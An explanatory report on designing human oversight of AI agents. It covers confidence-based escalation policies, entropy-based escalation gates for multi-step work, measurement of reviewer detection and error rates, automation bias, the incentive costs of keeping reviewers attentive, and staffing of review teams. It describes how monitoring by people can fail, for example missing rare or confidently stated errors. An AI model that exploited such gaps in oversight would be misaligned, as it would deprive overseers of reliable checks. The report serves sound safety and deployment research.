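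Nobody reviewed the escalated cases in this study. The researchers assumed that reviewers succeed 90% of the time for every agent and threshold, although they acknowledge that a selective policy may send people the hardest cases. The comparison between agents depends heavily on this assumption. With perfect reviewers, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 need nearly the same amount of review, 25.6% and 27.2% of cases, but with reviewers who succeed 80% of the time, those rates rise to 41.6% and 68.8%. Across all 496 policies, lowering the assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raises the average review rate from 53% to 76%, and 311 policies then send every case to a human.

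*CliniCARE-Bench* offers some evidence on whether 0.90 is realistic. Clinicians who checked a sample of the reference verdicts agreed with 64 of 70 (91%), but they worked from three AI-written reports on each case and did not search the patient's record themselves. They agreed with all 46 verdicts on which three AI models had been unanimous, but with only 18 of 24 (75%) where one model had dissented. When two clinicians separately judged the same 25 cases, they agreed on 80% of them. A good routing signal sends mostly difficult cases to people, so success on those cases could be nearer 75% than 90%. At 75%, Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify and GPT-5.4's would not. Settling the figure would require measuring reviewers at work.

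Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly identical accuracy only on the development half. The study's results by type of verdict imply that on the held-out half, Sonnet 5 was right on about 75% of all cases and GPT-5.4 on about 69%. Much of the gap between 84% and 78% on accepted cases therefore reflects a difference in overall accuracy. The difference in review rates is better supported, because it follows from thresholds that the researchers chose on the development half, where the two agents were about equally accurate. It persists at a target of 80%, where the rates are 41.6% and 59.2%.

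The calculation of the lower bound has a small flaw. In their method section, Chatrath and colleagues write that the bound should allow for chance variation in both the share of cases that go to review and the accuracy of the accepted ones. But their worked procedure in Appendix B.1 multiplies the lower bound on accuracy by the share observed in the held-out half, as if that share were exact. A rough recalculation that lets the share vary lowers the bounds by about 0.1 points at most. This would not overturn any pass, because the narrowest, GPT-5.6-Luna's, clears the target by 0.4 points. The choice of statistical method matters more. Hoeffding's inequality, a cautious bound that works for any scores between 0 and 1, would put the lower bound about six points below each estimate, and both GPT-5.6-Luna and MiniMax-M3 would fail.

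The bound also applies only to a particular mix of work. The 750 cases come from 25 audit questions with 30 patients each, and the agents' average accuracy ranged from 37% on one question to 92% on another. The bound gives no guarantee for a new question that a hospital adds. The proportions of verdicts also do not match ordinary practice. *CliniCARE-Bench* reports that its developers deliberately balanced the sample to include enough positive, negative and unclear cases, and warns against reading it as clinical prevalence, although Chatrath and colleagues describe the distribution as natural. Three AI models produced the reference verdicts, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases on which all three differed. Two of those models also power agents in the study.

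The stricter success test, which also counts procedural defects, raised the average review rate across all policies from 53% to 70%. At the 76% target, the share of cases needing review rose from about 38% to 100% for Google's two Gemini Flash agents. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 needed review rates of 41.6% and 46.9%, which halves the gap between them. The researchers write that this pair becomes undeployable under the stricter test, but they list both as qualifying in their results.

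### Confident errors and other routing signals

A confidence threshold can't catch a wrong answer that the agent states with high confidence. One case in *CliniCARE-Bench* concerns a patient with cirrhosis who came into hospital confused and with fluid in the abdomen. An infection of that fluid could have caused the confusion, but nobody had taken a sample, so the correct verdict was that the record lacked the necessary data. Thirteen of the 16 agents gave a definite answer anyway, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Gemini-3.5-Flash was wrong at 100%, so only reviewing every case would have stopped its answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct verdict with 0% confidence, so any threshold above zero would have sent it to a human unnecessarily.

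This pattern was general. When the record could not settle a question, the agents still gave a definite answer 21% to 55% of the time. They wrongly declined to answer only 7% to 17% of the questions that the record could settle.

The type of verdict can also help decide which cases a human should review. Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy that sends every "indeterminate" verdict to a human and applies the confidence threshold to the rest. It slightly reduced the average review rate, from 53.0% to 48.9%, because indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for definite ones. They had expected the policy to waste effort, since an indeterminate verdict can be correct. They conclude that an operator would do better using both signals than either alone. The rule could stop working if a new model became good at recognising unclear cases, so the operator would have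 to keep checking it.

Another option is to run the agent several times and escalate any case on which its verdicts differ. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict in all three attempts on 77% of a 148-case subset of *CliniCARE-Bench*, and it was right on 82% of those, compared with 72% overall. But it repeated the same wrong verdict on 13.5% of the cases, and more runs are unlikely to expose such consistent errors. Three runs also cost three times as much as one, and an operator has to include that cost in k_m.

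All these policies treat every error as equally bad. With READY, an operator can add a limit on severe losses, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, but the audit study did not use one. A held-out half has 375 cases, so its worst 1% is about four cases.

### Work in which any step can go wrong

A review at the end comes too late if the agent has already sent the order or paid the supplier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a check before each action. The agent escalates to a human if its estimated chance of success is too low, or if the action is irreversible or would exceed a spending limit. To use such a rule, an operator needs to know how often the agent will escalate and how many cases will still go wrong.

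*The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) estimates both from a log of how an organisation has handled the same process. The data cover 251,734 purchases in a multinational company's purchasing system, from the first order or request to payment. Purchases took about six recorded steps on average, and the longest took 990.

They model the process as a Markov chain, so the probability of each next step depends only on the current state and not on how the case got there. The state can be just the latest activity, such as "record invoice receipt", or it can also include the type of item, whether the invoice must match a delivery, the amount of money, and whether a person or a computer acted. If the log contains N(s) visits to state s and action a followed N(s, a) of them, the estimated probability of that action in state s is N(s, a)/N(s).

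More detailed states describe the work better, but they leave fewer past examples of each decision. If the state includes only the activity, there are 42 states, and 3.2% of the decisions in the log involve a state-action combination that occurred fewer than 1,000 times. If it includes all the details, there are 668 states, and the share rises to 12.5%. Even a log of 1.6 million events has relatively few examples of some decisions, and a clinic's log would be much smaller.

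The policy, which the researchers call an escalation gate, sends a decision to a human if any of these conditions holds:

- **Too few precedents.** The state occurred fewer than τ times in the log. The researchers set τ at 50.
- **Too many plausible next steps.** The entropy of the next step, H = −Σ p·log₂ p, is above a limit h₀, where p is the probability of each possible action. Entropy is 0 bits if the same step always follows, 1 bit if two steps are equally likely and 2 bits if four are.
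- **Too much money at stake.** The average value of purchases in that state is above a limit on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used 0.6. If the highest average for any state were $1 million, this limit would be about $4,000.

The same gate determines the operating cost. Pal and Bhattacharya write the expected cost of a case as:

C = c_A·E[T] + (c_H − c_A)·Σ D(s)·G(s)

E[T] is the average number of decisions in a case, c_A is the cost of a decision by the agent, and c_H is the cost of a decision by a human. D(s) is the average number of visits to state s per case, and G(s) is 1 if the gate escalates that state and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of D(s)G(s) over all states is the average number of human decisions per case. Every decision costs at least c_A, and each escalated decision adds c_H − c_A. The researchers also give a version with a penalty for each wrong decision the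 agent makes alone.

To test the method, they built a simple simulated agent from the earliest 80% of purchases and ran it on the remaining 50,347. When the gate allowed the agent to act, it took the most common next step in the log. A purchase counted as safe if every step the agent took alone matched what had happened in the real purchase.

| Entropy limit | Agent's steps that were right | Purchases that ended safely | Purchases completed correctly with no human | Human decisions per purchase |
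|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% | 3.02 |
| 2.0 bits | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% | 2.26 |
| 2.25 bits | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% | 1.90 |

Loosening the gate saves labour but lets more purchases go wrong. Suppose a human decision costs $5 and an agent decision costs $0.10. Moving from the strictest to the loosest setting in the table then saves about $5.50 per purchase, but the share of purchases that end safely falls by 10.4 percentage points. The change pays off only if a failed purchase costs less than about $53.

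The share of decisions that the agent handles alone is a poor guide to the share of cases it can complete without a human. In the full log, with a threshold of 1.5 bits, the gate would leave 53% of decisions to the agent, but only 7% of purchases would avoid human review throughout. At 2 bits, the figures are 72% and 50%. The jump comes from a few states that many purchases pass through. In the held-out test, 33 states accounted for 13% of decisions, but 69% of purchases passed through at least one of them. An operator who wants to reduce oversight should therefore study these states first, since a small change to the threshold there can remove human checks from a large share of cases.

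An agent can make mistakes in cases that never reach a human. At 2 bits, 42.3% of the held-out purchases never triggered the gate, but only 16.1% were completed without a mistake, so the agent made at least one error in more than 60% of the purchases it handled alone.

The method predicted the agent's accuracy on individual steps fairly well, with an average gap of 3.4 points, although the predictions in the table's range were all too high. It underestimated how many whole purchases would end safely, predicting 40% at 2 bits when the actual figure was 50%. The calculation multiplies the success probabilities of successive steps as if they were independent, but a purchase that follows the routine path tends to stay on it.

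These success rates are low partly because the agent was crude and the definition of an error was strict. The simulated agent only copied the most frequent action, and a capable language model that could read the documents might do much better. The test also counted any departure from the historical step as a mistake, even if another order of steps would have been just as good. But it counted every human decision as correct. If people were right 90% of the time, three independent decisions would all be right in only 73% of cases.

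### Why saved runs cannot be replayed

In the READY study, clinicians reviewed audits only after the agent had finished them, so changing the threshold affected which audits were reviewed but not their content. The researchers could therefore run each agent once on each case, save the 12,000 results and apply any threshold to them afterwards, which let them compare hundreds of policies without rerunning the agents.

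Saved runs are not enough to evaluate a policy when a human intervenes partway through. Suppose a renewal agent proposes the wrong dose at its third step and a physician corrects it. The agent then continues from the corrected order, and may ask the patient different questions and make a different mistake, or none. A saved run in which nobody intervened doesn't include those later steps. Chatrath and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to run or simulate each such policy from the start, which they leave to future work. Running all 496 of their policies on 750 cases would take 372,000 runs, with someone available to intervene in each.

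Pal and Bhattacharya face the same difficulty with their purchasing log. When their simulated agent chooses a wrong step, the log has no record of what would have followed, so the test marks the error and moves on to the next step that really occurred. A deployed agent would have to continue from its mistake, and might then reach states that are rare or absent in the log, where the estimates are weakest.

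In driving, a human's advice changes what happens next. If a remote assistant tells a stopped vehicle to go around an obstacle, the vehicle meets different traffic from then on, so a recording of the drive without that advice can't show what would have happened with it. Fleet operators therefore have to test a new assistance policy in simulation or on the road.

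## Measuring how well human reviewers catch errors

The clinical audit study assumed that reviewers settle 90% of the cases they receive. An operator can replace that assumption with a measurement by counting what reviewers do with correct outputs and with wrong ones. They can leave a correct output alone or spoil it. If the output is wrong, they have to notice the error and then fix it properly. The reviewer success rate is therefore:

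a_h = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p·d·c

Here p is the agent's error rate among the reviewed cases, f is the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, d is the detection rate, and c is the share of detected errors that reviewers fix correctly.

Suppose the agent is wrong on 45% of the cases it escalates, and reviewers spoil 5% of the correct outputs, notice 60% of the errors and correctly fix 90% of those they notice. Then a_h is 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.77. If that rate held for both agents in the audit study, Sonnet 5's policy, which needs 67.7%, would still qualify, but GPT-5.4's, which needs 80.5%, would not. The 45% is realistic, since the held-out results imply that both agents were wrong on roughly that share of the cases they escalated, but the other three values are invented.

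A low reviewer success rate can indicate good routing. If only 20% of the escalated cases were wrong, the same reviewers would score 87% because they would have fewer errors to find.

Review can also make results worse. It helps only if reviewers fix more outputs than they spoil, so p·d·c must exceed (1 − p)·f. With the values above, the agent has to be wrong on at least 8.5% of reviewed cases. If it were wrong on 2%, reviewers would lower the share of correct results from 98% to 94%. Reviewers who expect correct outputs may change fewer of them, so f might fall below 5%. Even so, a clinic that requires physicians to approve every action of a very accurate agent should measure f as carefully as d.

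### Collecting the numbers

To measure the detection rate, the operator puts cases with known errors into the ordinary queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. The agent's own past mistakes make the best test cases, because invented errors may be easier to spot. The test cases should include omissions, such as a finding the agent failed to mention. If a reviewer approves a test prescription, the software has to stop it from reaching a pharmacy.

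Measuring f requires knowing the right answers to ordinary cases. A second reviewer works through a random sample from scratch, without seeing the agent's answer or the first reviewer's decision, and a third person settles disagreements. The first reviewer's decision is hidden because people lean on human advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

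For each case, the operator records how long the review took, whether the reviewer noticed an error, what they changed and whether the final result was right. It is also useful to record which wrong answer a reviewer gave, because a reviewer who repeats the agent's mistake has failed to detect it and may need different training from one who replaces it with a different mistake. In a simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted a response as automation bias only if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion.

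The double-reviewed sample also gives a_h directly, but a small sample leaves the estimate very uncertain. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower confidence bound on a_h instead of the measured rate. If reviewers settle 38 of 50 escalated cases correctly (76%), the one-sided 95% bound is about 64%, which is too low for Sonnet 5's policy. If they settle 153 of 200 (76.5%), the bound is about 71%, which is high enough. Combining two 95% bounds, one for the agent and one for the reviewers, guarantees only 90% confidence overall, so an operator who wants 95% should calculate each at 97.5%.

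### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

Sánchez reviews the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography. In it, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

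*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller study of false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans, once with AI findings and once without. The table compares readers by experience, and its last two columns cover scans on which the AI falsely marked an aneurysm.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI rating right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI rating wrong | Brain scans rated clear, no AI | Brain scans rated clear, false AI finding |
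|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it gave full protection only in the aneurysm study, where each percentage comes from just 30 readings.

We can put the mammogram results directly into the formula. A correct rating despite a wrong suggestion means that the reader noticed and fixed the error, so d·c was 0.455 for the most experienced readers, and f was about 0.18. If 45% of cases were wrong, their success rate would be 66%, slightly below what Sonnet 5's policy requires. The least experienced readers would reach 53%, below the 55% from accepting every output unread. These figures are pessimistic because some of the "spoiled" ratings may be ordinary disagreement, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories are partly a matter of judgement, and because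 no patient's care depended on the answers.

People can also miss an error because the AI did not flag it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. The researchers deliberately used a set with unusually many AI errors, but the comparison suggests a missing alert can discourage people from looking.

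Language models cause similar problems in written cases. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians could consult a model on six cases. Half received its normal suggestions, and the rest received suggestions with serious errors planted in three cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood disorders but didn't help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit for the less experienced physicians.

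*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. This gives some reason for optimism, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

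The broadest evidence comes from meta-analysis. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 studies, mostly of older AI systems. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they did the same analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of the better of the two.

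That loss comes from only 171 comparisons, and results varied widely between experiments. It is also measured against a demanding baseline, whichever of the two did better in each experiment. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Most importantly for oversight, the experiments cover many kinds of collaboration and measure speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so they can't supply a value of a_h for a clinic. But they undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good AI system must improve it. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this pattern does not establish cause.

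### Rare errors and tired reviewers

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a pattern psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most of the misses to people who stop searching before they have looked at the target, because they have learned that there is usually nothing to find. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

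The detection rate therefore depends on the agent's error rate. By the laboratory figures, cutting errors fifty-fold, from 50% of cases to 1%, reduces the share of cases with a missed error only about twelve-fold, from 3.5% to 0.3%. A better agent still makes the system safer, but each hour of review catches fewer errors.

Seeded errors can distort the measurement because reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. If real errors occur in 1% of cases and the operator adds enough seeds to raise that to 10%, reviewers might miss 16% of errors during the test but 30% in normal work. Seeding only 1% of cases would reduce the distortion, but the operator would need 10,000 reviews to collect 100 seeded errors.

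Searching still images differs from watching for a brief event. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments use signals that soon vanish, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A safety driver often can't take a second look the way a prescription reviewer can, so an operator should not assume that a detection rate measured in one job applies to the other.

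Workload matters too, though the research on how to route cases around it relies on simulated people. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that considers both the difficulty of a case and the number of cases the reviewer has already handled. Their simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up and then declines according to:

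w(n) = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₀)))

Here w is the chance of a correct answer after n reviews, w_max and w_min are the best and worst levels, k sets how sharply performance falls, and n₀ is the number of reviews at which it falls fastest. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, the reviewer is right 96% of the time after 20 reviews and 73% of the time after 60.

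FALCON was more accurate than four other deferral methods at every level of human involvement. But those methods don't account for fatigue, and the reviewers in the test tired exactly according to the fatigue curve built into FALCON. The result shows that FALCON works if that curve is right, not that clinicians tire this way. A clinic could check whether they do by planting errors at different points in a shift and comparing detection rates.

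The number of cases each person can handle also limits routing. A policy that ignored capacity would send every hard case to the best reviewer, who would soon be overwhelmed. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that predicts each reviewer's chance of being right on each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. Training it requires only one reviewer's decision per case, which most workplaces already record. In tests on fraud alerts, DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but all nine fraud analysts were synthetic.

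### Loss of skill

A reviewer success rate measured at launch may not last, because people who rely on AI could lose the skills they need to check it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the live video. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, which Sánchez summarises, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, the rate in unassisted procedures was 22.4%. The study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods.

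A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For experienced endoscopists, this was 28.3% before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced endoscopists, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the rise from before AI to after its removal almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual endoscopists.

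The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% after adjustment, with a plausible range of 11% to 47%. Among experienced endoscopists in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a plausible range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Norwegian results therefore make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. The Norwegian endoscopists did only about 100 to 300 procedures each with AI, so years of use might have a different effect. An operator can check for a decline in detection by having reviewers complete some cases without the agent's output every few months.

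### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Even reviewers who keep their skills need a reason to use them. In research described by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to check an AI system costs more as the system improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on whether the final output is correct, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

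Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer $2 worth of effort per case and raises the chance of catching an error from zero to 60%. The clinic pays a bonus for every case that ends correctly. Checking affects the bonus only when the agent has made an error, so it is worthwhile for the reviewer only if:

bonus × p × 0.6 ≥ $2

The bonus has to be at least $33 with a 10% error rate and $333 with a 1% error rate. At the 1% rate, the clinic would pay the bonus on almost every case, because almost every case would end correctly anyway. Bastani and Cachon argue that a rational manager might then delay the better AI, run it without oversight or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

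Physicians also care about their patients and their licences, which may help them stay attentive. According to the Wharton summary, professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but the model does not measure how much such norms help. Experiments on visual search suggest that rewards have some effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal, but rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

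Paying reviewers to catch deliberately seeded errors can make checking worth their while even when real errors are rare. If 5% of cases contain a seeded error, a bonus of $67 for each one caught is enough. Reviewers would catch 60% of them, so the bonuses would average $2 per case, however rare real errors became. The scheme fails if reviewers learn to recognise the seeded errors.

### Remedies

Seeded errors are more useful for measuring detection than for improving it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity more than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets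 and giving feedback on them. It also increased false alarms, which in a clinic would mean that reviewers wrongly overrode more correct outputs.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Rotation plausibly helps, but it has been poorly tested. FALCON's simulated reviewers recover only between sessions, so its experiments can't show whether a short break or a change of task would help. An operator could find out by comparing detection rates under two schedules.

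Reviewers can also reach their own answer before they see the agent's. This should reduce anchoring, but it doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reconsidered after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but a similar share changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. An independent reading also takes about as long as doing the case without an agent, so it makes sense only for a small share of the work.

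The evidence is better for sending people fewer, well-chosen cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in the study lets the AI decide cases where it is confident and gives uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. With cases divided this way, showing people the prediction added almost nothing. A queue in which 45% of cases are wrong also avoids the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more errors when errors are rare.

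*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when a list contains more cancers than usual. Reviewers may do the same with escalated cases, where errors are concentrated, so an operator has to measure f and d on those cases. The agent's confident errors are never escalated. To find them, the operator needs a blind review of a random sample of accepted cases, where errors are rarer and reviewers are more likely to miss them.

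## Working out the cost and staffing of oversight

Blind second reviews, seeded errors and practice cases help keep reviewers reliable, but they also take paid time. The formula that Chatrath and colleagues use, k_m + k_h(1 − c), covers only the cost of running the agent and of reviewing escalated cases. A full budget has seven items:

1. Running the agent, including failed attempts and retries.
2. Review minutes, priced at the reviewer's full hourly cost with benefits and overheads.
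3. Waiting, such as a taxi that earns nothing while it stands still.
4. Training, both for new reviewers and whenever the agent changes.
5. Supervision of the reviewers, which includes scheduling them and following up the errors they miss.
6. Audit of the reviewers' work, through blind reviews and seeded errors.
7. Idle standby, the hours in which someone is on duty with no request to answer.

Some of these costs barely depend on how many cases the agent handles. An audit's precision, for example, depends mostly on how many cases the auditors read. If a clinic audits 200 cases a month and pays $15 for each of two blind readings per case, it spends $6,000 a month. That adds $6 to the cost of each case if the agent handles 1,000 cases a month, but only 30 cents if it handles 20,000.

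### What the agent costs to run

Mehta tested six agents on business tasks in 2025. Their success rates were similar, but their running costs ranged from $0.27 to $5.12 per task. This is a 19-fold spread, although the paper's abstract gives it as 50-fold. Because failed attempts cost money too, Mehta also divides total cost by the number of successful tasks, which gives $0.38 per success for the cheapest agent and $6.91 for the most expensive. The most expensive agent was also the most accurate. Its success rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than the cheapest agent's, so each additional success cost about $128.

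The tests used models such as GPT-4 and o3, so the prices are out of date. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives newer figures for agents that do command-line tasks while AI critics check their work. With one critic and one round of checking, the agent succeeded on 62.7% of tasks at $0.47 per attempt. Four critics working in parallel raised this to 65.8% at $0.62, and four successive rounds reached 66.1% at $0.77. The tasks differ from Mehta's, so the lower prices don't show how fast costs have fallen. But the results show the same diminishing returns, since the first extra $0.15 per attempt added 3.1 percentage points and the next $0.15 added only 0.3.

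At these prices, the human reviewer usually costs far more than the agent. If a physician costs $120 an hour and takes 7.5 minutes per case, each review costs $15. The $4.85 price difference between Mehta's cheapest and most expensive agents would pay for reviewing about a third of cases, so the more expensive agent would be worth buying only if it reduced the review rate by that much or prevented costly errors.

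*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this imbalance will grow. In its model, more computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, while slow feedback and a shortage of experts keep verification expensive, so companies are tempted to skip it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a team can't review more work just because its agents produce more.

### When a review pays for itself

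Suppose an agent makes an error with probability p, and each error that gets through causes a loss L. Without review, the expected loss per case is p·L. A review costs k_h and catches a share d of the errors, so the expected cost becomes k_h + p(1 − d)·L. Review is cheaper when:

p·d·L > k_h

This assumes that reviewers fix every error they detect and never make a correct output wrong. If detection were perfect, the condition would be the same as the escalation rule from *Act or Escalate?*.

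If the error probability is 2%, the detection rate is 70%, the loss per error is $10,000 and a review costs $15, each review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $10,000, or $140. That leaves $125 after paying the reviewer. If only one of these values changed, review would break even at an error probability of 0.21%, a detection rate of 7.5% or a loss of about $1,070 per error.

The result is more sensitive to spoiled outputs. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct outputs and each of those mistakes also costs $10,000, the added loss is $98 per review and the net saving falls to $27. At 2%, review costs more than it saves. But the two kinds of mistake often differ in severity. If a wrongly refused renewal costs only $200 in extra appointments, reviewers could spoil 5% of correct outputs and add less than $10 to the cost of each review.

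The condition should also be applied to each group of similar cases, because reviews can be worth doing on average but not in every group. Suppose the 2% average comes from equal numbers of doubtful cases with a 3.9% error rate and routine cases with a 0.1% error rate. Reviewing a doubtful case prevents $273 of loss, but reviewing a routine one prevents $7 and costs $15.

The same reasoning shows how long a review should take. In this example p·L is $200, so each extra percentage point of detection is worth $2, and a minute of the physician's time also costs $2. Extending the review is worthwhile as long as each added minute raises detection by more than one percentage point.

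Better software can shorten reviews without improving detection. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An operator could lower k_h to reflect the time saved, but should keep d the same until it has measured a change.

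For agents that work in steps, Pal and Bhattacharya charge a penalty λ for each of the agent's unreviewed errors, which leads to a similar rule. If people make no errors, a decision should go to a human when the agent's chance of error times λ exceeds the extra cost of a human decision. If a human decision costs $5, an agent decision costs $0.10 and the agent has a 30% chance of error, the decision should go to a human when λ is more than about $16. Charging for each error suits purchasing, where every mistake needs correcting, but it would overstate the loss if three wrong steps led to a single injury.

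L is the hardest number to estimate, particularly when a few catastrophes account for most of the average. The operator may not be the one who pays it. Passing the break-even test doesn't guarantee that the system meets its reliability target. Meeting that target may require reviews that cost more than they save.

### Staffing a standby team

A standby team has to be large enough for the requests that arrive, and its average workload is easy to calculate:

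average number of busy staff = request rate × handling time

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 3,000 driverless vehicles, each of which requests remote assistance once an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the fleet generates 90,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps 25 people busy on average. If requests triple, the fleet needs at least 75 people to keep up.

A team of exactly 25 would fall steadily behind. Requests arrive unevenly, and staff can't save up the quiet minutes to use in the busy ones. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to work out how many extra people they need. With a load of a (here 25) and m staff, the probability that a request has to wait is:

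P = X / (Σ aⁱ/i! + X), where X = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a)

The sum runs from i = 0 to m − 1. The average wait over all requests is P·h/(m − a), where h is the handling time. These are the results for the fleet:

| Staff on duty | Share of time busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 23 seconds |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 4.6 seconds |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 1.5 seconds |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | 0.1 seconds |
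| 40 | 63% | 0.4% | Under 0.01 seconds |

Waits grow steeply when staff are busy nearly all the time, because the formula divides by m − a, the number of spare people. Increasing the staff from 26 to 28 triples the spare capacity and cuts the average wait by four-fifths. A manager who sees that 35 people are idle 29% of the time might cut the team to 26, but the share of vehicles that have to wait would then rise from 4% to 78%.

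Small teams need proportionally more spare capacity than large ones. Suppose patients using a prescribing agent ask for a physician six times an hour, and each conversation takes ten minutes. This is enough work to keep one physician busy on average, but with two on duty a third of patients would wait, and it takes four to reduce that share to 2%. At $120 an hour each, four physicians cost $80 per request, of which $20 pays for the conversation itself. Clinics could lower this cost by sharing a team, provided its physicians are allowed to treat every clinic's patients.

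In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) applied the formula to all driving in the United States. If every vehicle were automated and needed help once every 397 hours, the country would need 4,074 remote operators if each request took one minute, or 37,538 if each took ten. Even the larger figure is less than 1% of the 4.4 million people employed as drivers. Little spare capacity is needed at this scale. With five-minute requests, tightening the target failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion per hour required only 6.3% more operators.

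The 397 hours come from Waymo's 2018 reports of how often its test vehicles left autonomous mode. Goodall warns that this rate is only a stand-in for how often vehicles would request help, because drivers sometimes chose to take over and a future vehicle might ask for help in situations that the test vehicles missed. The calculation also assumes that any operator can help any vehicle in the country, which competing companies would probably not allow.

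### Requests that arrive together

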